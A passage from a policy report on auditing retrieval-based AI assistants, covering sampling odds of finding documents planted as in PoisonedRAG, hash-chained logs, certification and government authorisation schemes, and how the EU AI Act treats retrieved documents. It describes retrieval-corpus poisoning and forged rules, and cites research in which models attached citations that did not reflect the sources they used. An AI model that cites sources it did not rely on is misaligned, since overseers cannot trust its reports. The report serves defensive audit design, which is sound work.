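$$P=1-\frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}\;\approx\;1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

If the agency has 100,000 documents, five of them planted as in PoisonedRAG, and the auditor reads 1,000 at random, she has only about a 5% chance of reading any of the planted ones (1 − 0.99⁵). To raise this to 95%, she would have to read about 45,000 documents, which at two minutes each would take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. She would also have to recognise a planted document as a forgery when she read it.

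Now suppose she checks whether changes had approval, and that 5% of them did not. With a large number of changes to draw from, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one unapproved change is

$$P=1-(1-0.05)^{n}$$

With 59 records, this comes to about 95%. Even at ten minutes a record, the work takes about ten hours.

The second calculation gives a much better result because a careless process affects a large share of the records, while five documents are only 0.005% of the corpus. Audits should therefore test the process more than the content. This also exposes less personal data to the auditor, who can check most approvals and hashes without reading claimants' letters.

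An auditor who finds no unapproved change in a sample of 59 can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all changes lacked approval, but not that every change was approved. She would need 299 records to detect a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence, and nearly 3,000 to detect a rate of 0.1%. If an intruder made a single unapproved change in a year with 2,000 changes, a sample of 59 would include it about 3% of the time.

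Sampling can miss rare events, so software has to match every change to an approval and compare every file with the signed manifest. The auditor can then test whether the software works. She can also test the admission check by planting documents it should reject. If she plants 20 and the check stops them all, it might still miss up to 14% of similar documents, at 95% confidence.

An audit of the process will not reveal a wrong limit that Hale typed and Pryce approved, so somebody still has to read some of the content. The auditor can choose what to read by asking the system the most important questions and seeing what it retrieves, since random selection is a poor way to choose. If 300 official rules set an amount or a limit, she could ask one question about each and read the five passages retrieved. That is at most 1,500 passages, and a forgery aimed at one of those questions has a good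 chance of being among them. Someone who knows the benefit rules should do this reading.

### What retrieval logs can prove

Sulpovar and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that shows why auditors need logs. A software agent approves a supplier under a company's risk policy. Six months later, an auditor questions the decision, because the company had changed the policy's threshold a year before the approval. The old version was still in the index beside the new one, and the company has no record of which version the agent received.

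To check what an assistant received when it answered a question, an auditor needs a record made at the time. Asking the question again would not settle the matter, because an embedding index may return different documents the second time. The model's wording can also vary, even at settings meant to prevent it. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at such a setting produced 80 different outputs.

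Operators can already get much of that record from their suppliers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of governing AI when a model answers a request rather than during training, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (Vertex AI) and Amazon (Bedrock). All four vendors offer some form of what Ansari calls retrieval provenance and citation logging. These logs record which documents the system retrieved, what content from them went to the model, and which sources the model cited. An auditor can use them to check whether the system searched only authorised collections and whether the sources contain what the answer claims.

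These checks work only if the log is accurate, but the logs are not tamper-evident, so someone could alter one without being detected. The model writes the citations itself, and nothing binds them to the text it used. Ansari also found that none of the four vendors offers cryptographic provenance for retrieval corpora, so an operator cannot get signed proof from them that a retrieved passage came from a particular approved document.

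Ansari rated each method against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user, and someone who modifies the model. Retrieval logging gave only partial protection against four of them and inadequate protection against two, and the rating did not apply to the other six. The deployer matters most in an audit because the agency under audit runs the system that produces the log.

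Ansari did not test the products but read the vendors' documentation as it stood on 22 May 2026, and vendors may have added features since. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure because its OpenAI service largely overlaps with OpenAI's own. A second rater checked the readiness ratings of only seven of the 20 methods and agreed exactly on five. But the main finding about provenance concerns whether a feature exists, which is easier to establish from documentation than how well it works.

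An operator can make its own log tamper-evident by chaining the entries. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry, the software stores with it the hash

$$h_i=H(e_i\,\Vert\,h_{i-1})$$

Each hash depends on the one before, so changing an entry from March changes every later hash. The agency could still recompute the whole chain, but if it sends the latest hash to an outside party every evening, it cannot rewrite earlier days without contradicting the hash that party holds. *AuditWeave* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident ledger of this general kind, which lets a reviewer start from one conclusion and trace the documents, retrievals and processing steps behind it. It also covers ordinary data processing, which is useful when an answer depends on a table that other software compiled.

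A hash chain cannot show that the software failed to log a question. To test for missing entries, the auditor can ask the live assistant 20 questions from ordinary accounts, note the times, and then check that all 20 appear in the log.

A standard should also require the log to record the text that entered the prompt. Ozturk and Aydiner examined 221 selected cases in their own organisation's system and found that in 118 of them, the text containing the answer was lost while the software was preparing the model's input. After a repair, the text survived in all 221. Before the repair, a log of search results would have listed the lost passages as retrieved, although the model never received them.

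Even a perfect log records only what the model received, not what it relied on. Ozturk and Aydiner cite earlier research in which up to 57% of citations did not reflect the model's use of the source. The model had apparently produced a claim from its training and then attached a suitable document. To test reliance, an auditor can change a fact in an isolated copy of the source and see whether the answer changes to match. Ozturk and Aydiner tried this, and all five answers gave the altered value. They did not complete the full test, and five answers are too few to prove much, but the method requires few resources. At the agency, the auditor could change eighteen hours to nineteen in a copy of HS-14. If the assistant still answered "eighteen", it might be using a staff note, a cached answer or its training.

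### Who could do the audit

ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* distinguishes assessments by the organisation itself, by a customer or partner, and by an independent body. Most operators could choose among several kinds of auditor.

| Auditor | What the auditor examines | Who pays | How often | Are retrieval sources in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Whatever the organisation's leaders ask for, including live tests | The operator | As often as the operator likes | If the leaders include them |
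| Accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 | The system for managing AI, including policies, procedures and a sample of records | The operator | Every year, with a full renewal every third year | Apparently yes, but the operator can exclude controls if it gives reasons |
| SOC 2 accountant | Security controls that the company has described | The company under audit, often a supplier | Usually every year | Only if the company's description covers them |
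| Government assessor | Controls from an official catalogue such as SP 800-53 | Public funds or, under schemes such as FedRAMP, the supplier | Depends on the scheme | If the operator counts the corpus as part of the system |

Internal auditors are best placed to run the tests described above. They can get access quickly, repeat a test every month and learn how the agency's rules work. But they depend on the organisation they examine, so they should report to someone other than the manager who runs the assistant. The agency could also audit the publisher of its legal database, if its contract with the publisher gives it that right.

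Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 has the clearest public rules, and the standard's wording seems broad enough to include retrieval. One control requires an organisation to set quality requirements for data used to "develop and operate" an AI system. BIS defines data resources as data used at any stage of the system's life, which includes HS-14.

An audit may never cover HS-14, because an organisation chooses which of the standard's 38 reference controls apply and records its reasons in a statement of applicability. Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says auditors assess controls mainly through that statement. Its *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001—and ISO 9001—Can Help* (2024), an early reading of the data controls by the audit firm Schellman, also emphasises training. The paper gives checks for poisoned training data as an example and does not mention retrieval.

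The rules for certifiers give an auditor some grounds to insist that a system's data sources be covered. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of them in its checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the client's risk assessment covers connections to outside services, such as databases. An agency whose assistant answers from documents would find it hard to argue that those documents are not significant.

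A certificate covers only how the organisation manages AI. It must state that it does not authorise labels on products or services, so the agency could not advertise its assistant as certified. ISO/IEC (2025) allows a separate product certification scheme to reuse the management certificate to avoid repeating tests. A standard for data sources could do the same, using the access, deletion and planting tests to certify the product.

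A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls. It always covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as confidentiality. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report covers how they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, which makes it more useful for a corpus that keeps changing. But the company writes the system description that the accountant examines. If that description covers servers and staff passwords but leaves out the index, the report can be entirely favourable even though no one tested a document.

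Buyers can easily read too much into a supplier's certificates. Ansari notes that Anthropic publishes a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 42001 certification. These cover Anthropic's operations, so an agency that builds an assistant on Anthropic's model would learn nothing from them about who can edit the agency's own staff notes.

### Independence and skills

The organisation under audit normally chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to keep the client happy. European Accreditation's *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) describes how some certifiers issued certificates that expired after one year instead of three, partly to make sure that clients paid for the next audit. A ruling in March found that this broke the rules. The practice shows how closely certification and fees are connected, though it does not show that anyone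 passed a bad system.

According to NABCB, a certifier must not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits. The people who did the audit must not decide on the certificate. Auditors may point out opportunities for improvement but must not recommend specific solutions. These rules are meant to limit the conflict of interest, but a client can still look for a more lenient certifier. For systems that decide people's benefits, a regulator could assign the auditor and charge the operator a fixed fee.

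Advance notice is another problem, because the certifier has to agree the audit dates with the client. The client can also object to members of the audit team. The certifier may make unannounced visits to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up a suspension. A client can also ask to withhold raw data because it is confidential, and operators whose corpora contain claimants' letters will often have good reasons to do so. The certifier then has to judge whether it can audit properly without the data. If it cannot, the audit does not go ahead.

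An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year with AI systems, which can be part of the four. She also needs 24 hours of relevant training and prior audit experience. These minimums are sensible, but she could meet the AI requirement by working only on image recognition, without ever working with a retrieval index. The team as a whole must cover the client's technology, and outside experts can help under an auditor's direction. For the benefits agency, the team would need someone who can inspect a vector database and someone who knows the benefit rules. Both may be hard to find because the market is new. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported in January that BSI had become the first certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by UKAS,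 Britain's national accreditation body.

The way audit time is calculated may also be a poor fit for retrieval systems. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) bases it on the number of people involved in the organisation's AI processes, with adjustments for other factors. A team of three can run an assistant that draws on 100,000 documents and five outside sources. Unless the adjustments account for the number of documents and sources, the auditor may have too little time for the most important tests.

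### Yearly audits and hourly changes

A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each of the first two. The benefits agency's corpus can change every hour. If a forged note stays in the corpus for three weeks and the auditor inspects it on one random day of the year, she has about a 6% chance of inspecting while the note is there. With good logs and old backups, she can check what the corpus contained earlier, but by then caseworkers may have stopped people's payments because of the note.

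Software can run the repetitive checks all year. Each hour, it could compare every official rule with the signed manifest, which takes an ordinary server minutes for 100,000 documents. Whenever a rule changed, it could look for the matching approval. Once a day, it could use a caseworker's account to ask about a marked note in the fraud team's folder, and confirm that a test document deleted the previous day had disappeared. These checks would find many failures within a day, and most of the checks don't require judging what a document means.

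Continuous checks create work because someone has to deal with the alerts. If a check wrongly flags 1% of documents and the agency changes 200 rules and notes a day, staff get two false alarms a day, which they can investigate. If the check also scans 10,000 e-mails a day, they get another 100 and will probably begin to ignore the alerts. The agency should reserve immediate alerts for official rules and access failures, and handle e-mail mainly by limiting what an e-mail can trigger.

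The operator also controls the checking software and could switch it off or hide its results. To make this harder, the agency could send each day's results to an outside party with the latest hash from the retrieval log, so a missing day would be obvious. The yearly auditor would then examine whether the checks ran, which alerts they raised and how staff responded. She should also be able to plant a harmless test document between visits without warning the agency. The usual rules for certifiers provide for unannounced audits only in special circumstances, so a standard for data sources would need to authorise these tests explicitly.

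## Enforcement in government

In the US federal government, a senior agency official must approve each information system in writing before it goes live, and can later restrict it or shut it down. Any security control included in that approval becomes a condition of running the system. An auditor who finds that the benefits agency's assistant shows fraud notes to the wrong caseworkers can report the problem, but normally has no power to switch the assistant off.

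### From NIST's catalogue to permission to operate

The procedure is based on the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which makes the head of each federal agency responsible for protecting the agency's information, including information that contractors handle for it. NIST supplies the technical detail and a risk management framework that sets out the steps. NIST describes the framework as technology neutral, so an agency can apply it to an AI assistant without modification.

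Suppose the benefits agency is federal. (FISMA doesn't directly bind state agencies, which run many American benefits, though they may have to accept similar controls to receive federal data.) The agency's staff first draw an authorisation boundary around everything the official will approve. If they include only the software and servers, nobody will test HS-14, the rule on working hours. The boundary should therefore also enclose the corpus, the index, the cache of answers and the assistant's memory, and staff should list each outside source as a connection across it.

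Staff then rate how much harm a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause: low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings sets the level of the whole system:

$$\text{system level}=\max(\text{confidentiality},\ \text{integrity},\ \text{availability})$$

A leaked fraud note or a wrongly stopped supplement would do serious harm, so the agency would probably rate both confidentiality and integrity as moderate. It might rate availability as low, because caseworkers can look up the rules themselves for a day. The system's overall rating is therefore moderate, and the agency starts from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53.

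Next, staff adapt the baseline to the system and fill in its blanks, which can make optional advice binding. For example, the agency might copy a value from one of NIST's planned AI overlays into its security plan, so that the integrity control covers "every document, passage and embedding the system can retrieve". Once the official approves the plan, assessors test the assistant against that wording. The agency can add the provenance control in the same way.

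An assessor then examines records, interviews staff and tests the controls. At the moderate level, the assessor must be independent of the people who run the system. The agency records each weakness the assessor finds in a plan of action and milestones, along with who will fix it and by when.

The security plan, her report and this list go to the authorising official, who must be a government employee and accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The official can grant an authority to operate, attach conditions to it or refuse it. The agency then keeps testing its controls and reporting significant changes, which is called continuous monitoring. Connecting caseworkers' mailboxes should count as a significant change even if no software changes, because it lets strangers add text to the corpus.

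Each year an outside auditor or the agency's inspector general, a legally independent internal watchdog, evaluates the whole security programme and tests a selection of systems. The results go to Congress and to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management. An inspector general can put pressure on the agency's leaders but cannot withdraw the assistant's authority to operate. In an agency with hundreds of systems, evaluators may not test the assistant for years.

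### What a failed check could stop

The authorising official rarely has to choose between ignoring a failure and shutting everything down.

| Failed check | What the official could do | What caseworkers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The index has lost the fraud team's permissions | Refuse to authorise the assistant until staff remove the fraud notes | A later launch, or an assistant without fraud notes |
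| The hash of HS-14 does not match the manifest | Block HS-14 until the policy department restores it | No answers about working hours |
| The list of sources omits the mailboxes | Disconnect them and order a new assessment | No summaries of claimants' e-mails |
| Two of 59 sampled changes had no approval | Set a deadline for repairing the approval process | Nothing |
| Nobody can establish what the assistant is able to fetch | Suspend the authority to operate | No assistant |

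None of these responses is automatic. FISMA leaves the decision to the official, who may work for the leaders who promised to launch the assistant in spring. A mismatched hash could only be recorded in the plan of action while caseworkers keep reading the altered rule.

The agency can reduce this risk by agreeing on the consequences in advance. For instance, the authority to operate could state that the assistant must stop using any official rule whose hash doesn't match until the policy department has checked the rule. Software can apply that condition within minutes, without a meeting.

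This only works if the assistant can keep running with one source disconnected. If it can't, the official has to choose between leaving a forged rule in use and shutting down the assistant for every caseworker, and will be tempted to leave the rule. A standard should therefore require that operators be able to disconnect each source separately and block individual documents.

### Cloud services and FedRAMP

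Most agencies will buy at least part of their assistant as a cloud service. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses these services so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. According to FedRAMP (2025), its founding act and OMB's memorandum M-24-15 "patched" FISMA by letting FedRAMP set the processes that agencies must follow to assess, authorise and monitor cloud services.

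FedRAMP has been replacing its old process with a new one called 20x. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, announced priority in 20x for conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely (GSA, 2025). To qualify, a service had to be in demand, available through GSA's main purchasing schedule and able to meet the 20x pilot's requirements within two months. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first on FedRAMP's priority list. OpenAI guaranteed that customers' data would be kept separate and protected, and planned to complete a Low authorisation by early November.

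The benefits agency's assistant is a moderate system, so a Low authorisation would not be enough. According to FedRAMP (2026), a second pilot tested the Moderate requirements between November 2025 and March 2026. It drew 14 qualifying submissions, and the first services received pilot authorisations on 6 March.

How much of the assessment covers retrieved data depends on who stores the data. If the supplier hosts the index, the assessment can cover the index's encryption and the separation of one customer's passages from another's. It cannot establish whether Pryce read Hale's edit to HS-14, or whether the agency connected the wrong folder. An agency official still has to authorise the agency's use of the service, and somebody should examine the documents at that stage.

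### OMB's memoranda on using and buying AI

Two OMB memoranda from April 2025 add duties specific to AI. M-25-21 governs how agencies use it, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) refers to both, so they were still current when GSA drafted its first contract clause on AI in early 2026.

M-25-21 has the stronger sanction, since an agency must stop using a system for a high-impact purpose if it can't meet the minimum practices. An AI use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, even when a person makes the final decision. An assistant that caseworkers consult before stopping a supplement would probably qualify. The minimum practices include testing the system before launch, writing an impact assessment, monitoring the system, providing human oversight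 and offering people a way to appeal.

The impact assessment must also consider the quality of data used in a system's training and operation. That wording includes HS-14. But it sets no test for quality, so an agency could satisfy it by describing the merits of its policy department, without comparing any hashes.

M-25-22 focuses more on how suppliers use the government's data. For example, contracts must bar a supplier from training its commercial models on non-public agency data without consent. This protects staff notes from misuse by the supplier, but a forged note could still mislead a caseworker.

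### GSA's contract clause

GSA has gone furthest in turning such policies into contract terms. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), published by the news site FedScoop, describes a clause that GSA issued as a "class deviation", meaning that it applies without waiting for formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Its text changed considerably between the June draft, summarized in the law firm Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), and the final version, covered in the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

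| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All AI systems | Language models, except in common products such as word processors | Products in which a language model is a material feature, including document tools |
| Retrieval | The system must give links to its sources and relevant excerpts | Contractors must not embed partisan judgments through "RAG references" or other settings | GSA dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgments |
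| Suppliers further down the chain | The main contractor answers for all of them | Duties depend on each supplier's role | Duties apply to those that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |

The March draft would have helped auditors most, because links and excerpts let them compare an answer with its source. An agency that wants links and excerpts should require them in its own order rather than rely on the clause.

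Tying duties to government data suits retrieval well, because a company that only hosts the agency's index handles a lot of that data without having built any model. The chip maker Nvidia argued in its comments that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The contractor must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes outputs substantially less truthful. A faulty update to the search software could qualify if it caused the system to return last year's rules.

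The government may run automated assessments for truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. The benefits agency could use this right to plant test documents and ask about them. It could also test for "unsolicited ideological content", which is one of the listed factors, but this would be less useful and a much vaguer ground for suspending a service than a mismatched hash. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and that contractors should be able to understand what they have to do (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*).

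Record-keeping is harder because auditors need to see the passages that the model received. The June draft called for audit logs that track processing without capturing government data, so that a supplier's staff can't read it. The agency can meet both needs if the supplier logs only each passage's identifier, version and hash, and the agency keeps the text in its own archive. The identifiers need protection too. Wiley reports that the final clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works. A list of the fraud notes that caseworkers opened last month would fit that definition.

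The clause is mainly meant to protect government data inside language model systems, and the agency must still determine whether HS-14 is genuine. The clause also does not automatically apply to an assistant that the agency has already bought, because GSA (2026) lets the contracting officer decide whether to add such changes to existing contracts.

### The Pentagon's framework

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the Pentagon must then build the framework into its purchasing regulations and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for checking contractors' security. Contractors that fail to comply could eventually lose their eligibility for contracts.

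Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* lists subjects the framework must cover, including supply chains, adversarial tampering, theft of systems and data, and incident reporting. A poisoned corpus is a clear case of tampering, so the Pentagon could include retrieved data in the framework. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, the act also calls for requirements that weigh costs against benefits, which favours inexpensive measures such as hashes and write permissions.

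Two neighbouring sections could easily draw attention towards models, although an assistant whose model passes every test could still answer from a forged document. Section 1512 required a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, which would have been mid-June 2026 (GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*). Section 1533 requires a separate framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, with standards for their performance, testing and security (WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025).

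The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the section 1513 framework yet, and the framework may not affect contractors until some time after it is published. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* says that provisions that depend on new purchasing regulations sometimes take two to four years or longer to take effect.

### France

France has a close counterpart to the authority to operate. In an *homologation de sécurité*, or security approval, a responsible official reviews a system's risks and formally accepts those that remain, for a limited time. ANSSI's guide to retrieval can become binding through this process, much as a NIST overlay can in the US government. If the official approves an assistant on condition that it follows particular recommendations, whoever runs the assistant must follow them.

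The state's AI doctrines differ in that they apply to many systems at once. DINUM's doctrine of 3 December 2026 covers AI in software development across the state's information systems, except classified systems and certain military ones. It doesn't govern an assistant for caseworkers, but it deals with some of the same problems. One mandatory rule requires control over a coding agent's environment, including the servers it connects to and the files it imports. This covers much of what the agent reads, as well as the model behind it. Another mandatory rule bars the agent from altering logs or the version history.

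The doctrine also covers contractors sensibly. Those who work on the administration's own computers or development platforms must follow the rules directly, while those who use their own equipment must follow them under clauses in their contracts. A standard for data sources could likewise use a contract to bind the publisher of the agency's legal database.

DINUM decided against a general ban on commercial coding tools because it expected developers to use them secretly, without a contract or supervision. Similarly, if the agency's retrieval assistant refused half of all questions because documents lacked signatures, caseworkers might start pasting claimants' letters into private chatbots. A mandatory rule therefore has to leave staff with a usable assistant.

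A security standard needs someone to check compliance. French administrations must send DINUM figures on their use of commercial coding tools every six months, but DINUM can't tell from a count of users whether anyone isolated the agent or reviewed its code.

### The United Kingdom

The British government's scheme, GovAssure, began in 2023 and replaced a system in which departments assessed their own security. A department identifies its critical systems and rates them against the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework. An independent reviewer then checks the ratings, and the department agrees on a plan to deal with the weaknesses.

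The framework describes results that an organisation should achieve, such as protecting data from unauthorised changes, and leaves most methods open. A reviewer could reasonably ask how the department protects the documents an assistant retrieves. She could instead concentrate on servers and passwords, since she is not required to test whether an index has kept a folder's permissions.

GovAssure has less direct power over a service than an authorising official does. It produces findings and an improvement plan but doesn't grant permission to operate, so a poor result doesn't by itself take a system offline. It also concentrates on critical systems, so a department could class its payment system as critical and leave out the assistant that tells caseworkers whom to pay. A simple remedy would be to include any assistant whose answers can change a decision made with a critical system.

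### Waivers and self-assessment

All these schemes let someone decide that a requirement doesn't apply. Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency has to report waivers to OMB and publish a summary. An authorising official can achieve a similar result less publicly by accepting a weakness and leaving it in the plan of action year after year.

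Some waivers are reasonable, such as when the agency has to load an emergency benefit rule on a Sunday, before a second person can approve it. That waiver should name the document and expire on Monday evening. Nobody should be able to waive the requirement to list sources, because without the list neither the official nor an inspector general can know what the other waivers cover.

Self-assessment is harder to avoid. GSA's clause lets contractors demonstrate compliance through subcontractors' attestations, records of their own checks, and the terms they pass down. An attestation takes little effort and may be wrong, but in the United States a false one can lead to an expensive settlement. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 between the Justice Department and companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without doing the work to comply.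 This threat deters suppliers only if someone can discover a false attestation, for example by searching a supplier's disks for agency embeddings it claims to have deleted.

### Sources that another agency owns

The assistant might also answer questions about tax credits using the tax authority's website. The benefits agency's official can approve the assistant but has no power over the tax authority's editors. The tax authority has its own official, who may have approved the website for people to read without considering that another agency's software would use it to help decide claims.

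Patil proposes grading such sources by how well the operator can verify them. If the agency has confirmed only the web address, a document gets a trust score of at most 0.5. Recording its hash on arrival raises the maximum to 0.6, agreement with several official sources raises it to 0.8, and a full signature raises it to 1. Legal questions need a score of at least 0.8, so the assistant would not use an unsigned tax page to answer one unless several official sources agreed with it.

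The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the agency could use the scheme before the tax authority starts signing its pages. Patil estimates that the checks would add about ten minutes to indexing 100,000 documents. The accompanying mapping to NIST's controls needs more work before an assessor could use it. It relies partly on SA-12, a supply-chain control that NIST replaced with a new family of controls in the 2020 edition of SP 800-53.

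If ten agencies use the tax authority's pages, it makes little sense for all ten to investigate how its editors work. The tax authority could sign its pages, have its publishing process assessed once and share the results, much as a cloud supplier does under FedRAMP. It should also agree in writing to warn the other agencies about corrections and stolen accounts. Each agency's authorising official would still have to decide whether the pages are suitable for that agency's use.

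### Too few assessors

In mid-2024, FedRAMP's reviews were not keeping up with demand. More than 75 services that agencies had already authorised were waiting for its review, and it had averaged fewer than 50 authorisations a year for five years (FedRAMP (2025)). It then changed its process, completed 144 authorisations in fiscal 2025 and cleared the backlog, according to FedRAMP's account of the 20x programme.

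That recovery is encouraging, but it involved cloud services, where assessors already had established methods. Assessors who also know retrieval systems are probably much harder to find. Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that one in three government cybersecurity posts was vacant or held by temporary staff.

If software handles the routine checks, agencies can save their assessors for new sources, waivers and the rules that affect the most people. Small agencies will probably never have enough work to employ a retrieval specialist full time, so they would do better to share a team that visits each in turn.

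## Enforcement in companies

A private firm can usually connect a chatbot to its documents without asking anyone's permission. The pressure to protect those documents has to come from what the firm could lose, such as money, a customer, its insurance cover or access to a service it needs. A firm that thinks only about money will follow a requirement when

$$q\times S>C$$

Complying pays when *qS* > *C*, where *q* is the chance each year that someone catches the firm breaking the requirement, *S* is the resulting loss to the firm, and *C* is the yearly cost of complying. If a signed manifest and second-person approval cost €10,000 a year and getting caught costs €2 million, complying pays once *q* exceeds 0.5%.

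Retrieval tends to keep *q* low. Suppose a European bank's loan officers use an assistant that answers from the bank's lending rules, applicants' files and e-mails, and a licensed feed of credit data. One rule caps an applicant's debts at 40% of income. If someone changes the 40 to 30, the assistant will advise refusing people who qualify. A refused applicant never sees the altered rule, and the loan officer has little reason to doubt it.

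### Retrieved documents in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses in Annex III, the Act's main list of such systems. The bank's assistant probably qualifies as high-risk because it helps assess individuals' creditworthiness, although the bank might argue that the assistant does only preparatory work, which Article 6(3) can exempt. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about returns would not qualify, nor would most office assistants.

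Article 10 of the EU AI Act, on data governance, covers only training, validation and testing data, so it doesn't apply to the documents a system retrieves. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the article requires datasets to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A forged debt limit in a retrieved document would fail that test if it applied. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, reworded Article 10(1) but kept the same three categories of data.

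*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Retrieval doesn't fit any parameters, so the lending rules aren't training data. The bank's test questions may count as validation data, which helps to tune a system's settings, or as testing data, which provides an independent evaluation before launch. According to *RAG Chatbot*, the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator RTR checks its own chatbot against a pool of questions with known answers and sources, and let the developer see only half of the questions. If the bank did the same, Article 10 would govern its questions but not its lending rules.

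The definition of input data in Article 3(33) fits better. It covers data "provided to or directly acquired by an AI system" from which the system produces an output. The assistant acquires a passage from the lending rules and bases its answer on it, so the passage is arguably input data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a copy stored after the amendments, has the same wording.

Paul and Nandy (2026) argue instead, in *Governance-as-Code*, that in its effect on behaviour a retrieval corpus is part of the system's training data, and that a firm using the system owes documentation for it. They are right that changing the documents can change the answers as much as retraining would. But the Act defines training data by how the system uses it, and Germany's Datenschutzkonferenz has pointed out that retrieval is not comparable to training because it leaves the model unchanged. The Datenschutzkonferenz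 was discussing data protection law, so its view supports the narrower reading of "training data" but does not settle the question.

The input-data reading is harder to apply to an index that the bank built months ago. The index is arguably a component of the system, and if it is, the system acquires nothing by searching it. A web page that the assistant fetches during a conversation fits the definition much better.

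| If retrieved documents are | The main duty is | Who owes it | Would a forged debt limit breach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Article 10: data quality | The provider | Probably |
| Input data | Article 26(4): relevance and representativeness | A deployer that controls the data | Perhaps not |
| Part of the system | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The provider | It depends on how the forgery got in |

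A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the bank builds the assistant for its own staff, it is both. Article 15 applies to a high-risk system whichever reading is right, but the classification determines whether the bank has any duty concerning the documents themselves. Under the amended Act, the Commission is to issue guidelines on Article 26, among other subjects, and addressing retrieved documents in those guidelines, even in a single sentence, would remove much of the doubt.

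### What Articles 26 and 15 would require

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must ensure that input data is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls the data. A rule that the bank withdrew last year is arguably no longer relevant to a new application. But a forged rule about debt limits is relevant in subject, and Article 26(4) does not mention integrity or provenance. Representativeness makes sense for a table of past loans but makes little sense for a single rule, which suggests that the drafters had predictive systems in mind.

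The words about control are also ambiguous, because the bank controls whether its assistant can fetch from a website but not what the website publishes. If control covers only the content, a bank that searched the open web would owe less care than one that maintained its own library.

The first paragraph of Article 26 is more useful because it requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. A provider could write source requirements into those instructions, for example that the assistant may answer loan questions only from documents in a signed manifest. A bank that ignored this instruction would break the Act even if it remained unclear what counts as input data. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them. That may be too short for a borrower who complains after a year, and the article doesn't require the logs to contain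 the retrieved passages.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, which is mainly the provider's responsibility, requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. This clearly covers an outsider who breaks in and changes the debt limit in a lending rule. The article also lists specific attacks, but it defines data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set. A poisoned lending rule would therefore have to fall under either the general requirement or another listed attack, inputs designed to make the model err.

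Two of this report's recurring cases don't fit Article 15's provision on attacks well. A dishonest editor has authority to change the rules, so he is not an unauthorised third party. Someone who publishes a false web page and waits for the assistant to find it may not have exploited any vulnerability. Another paragraph of Article 15 could fill part of the gap, because it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment, whether or not an attack caused them. Two lending rules that contradict each other are such an inconsistency.

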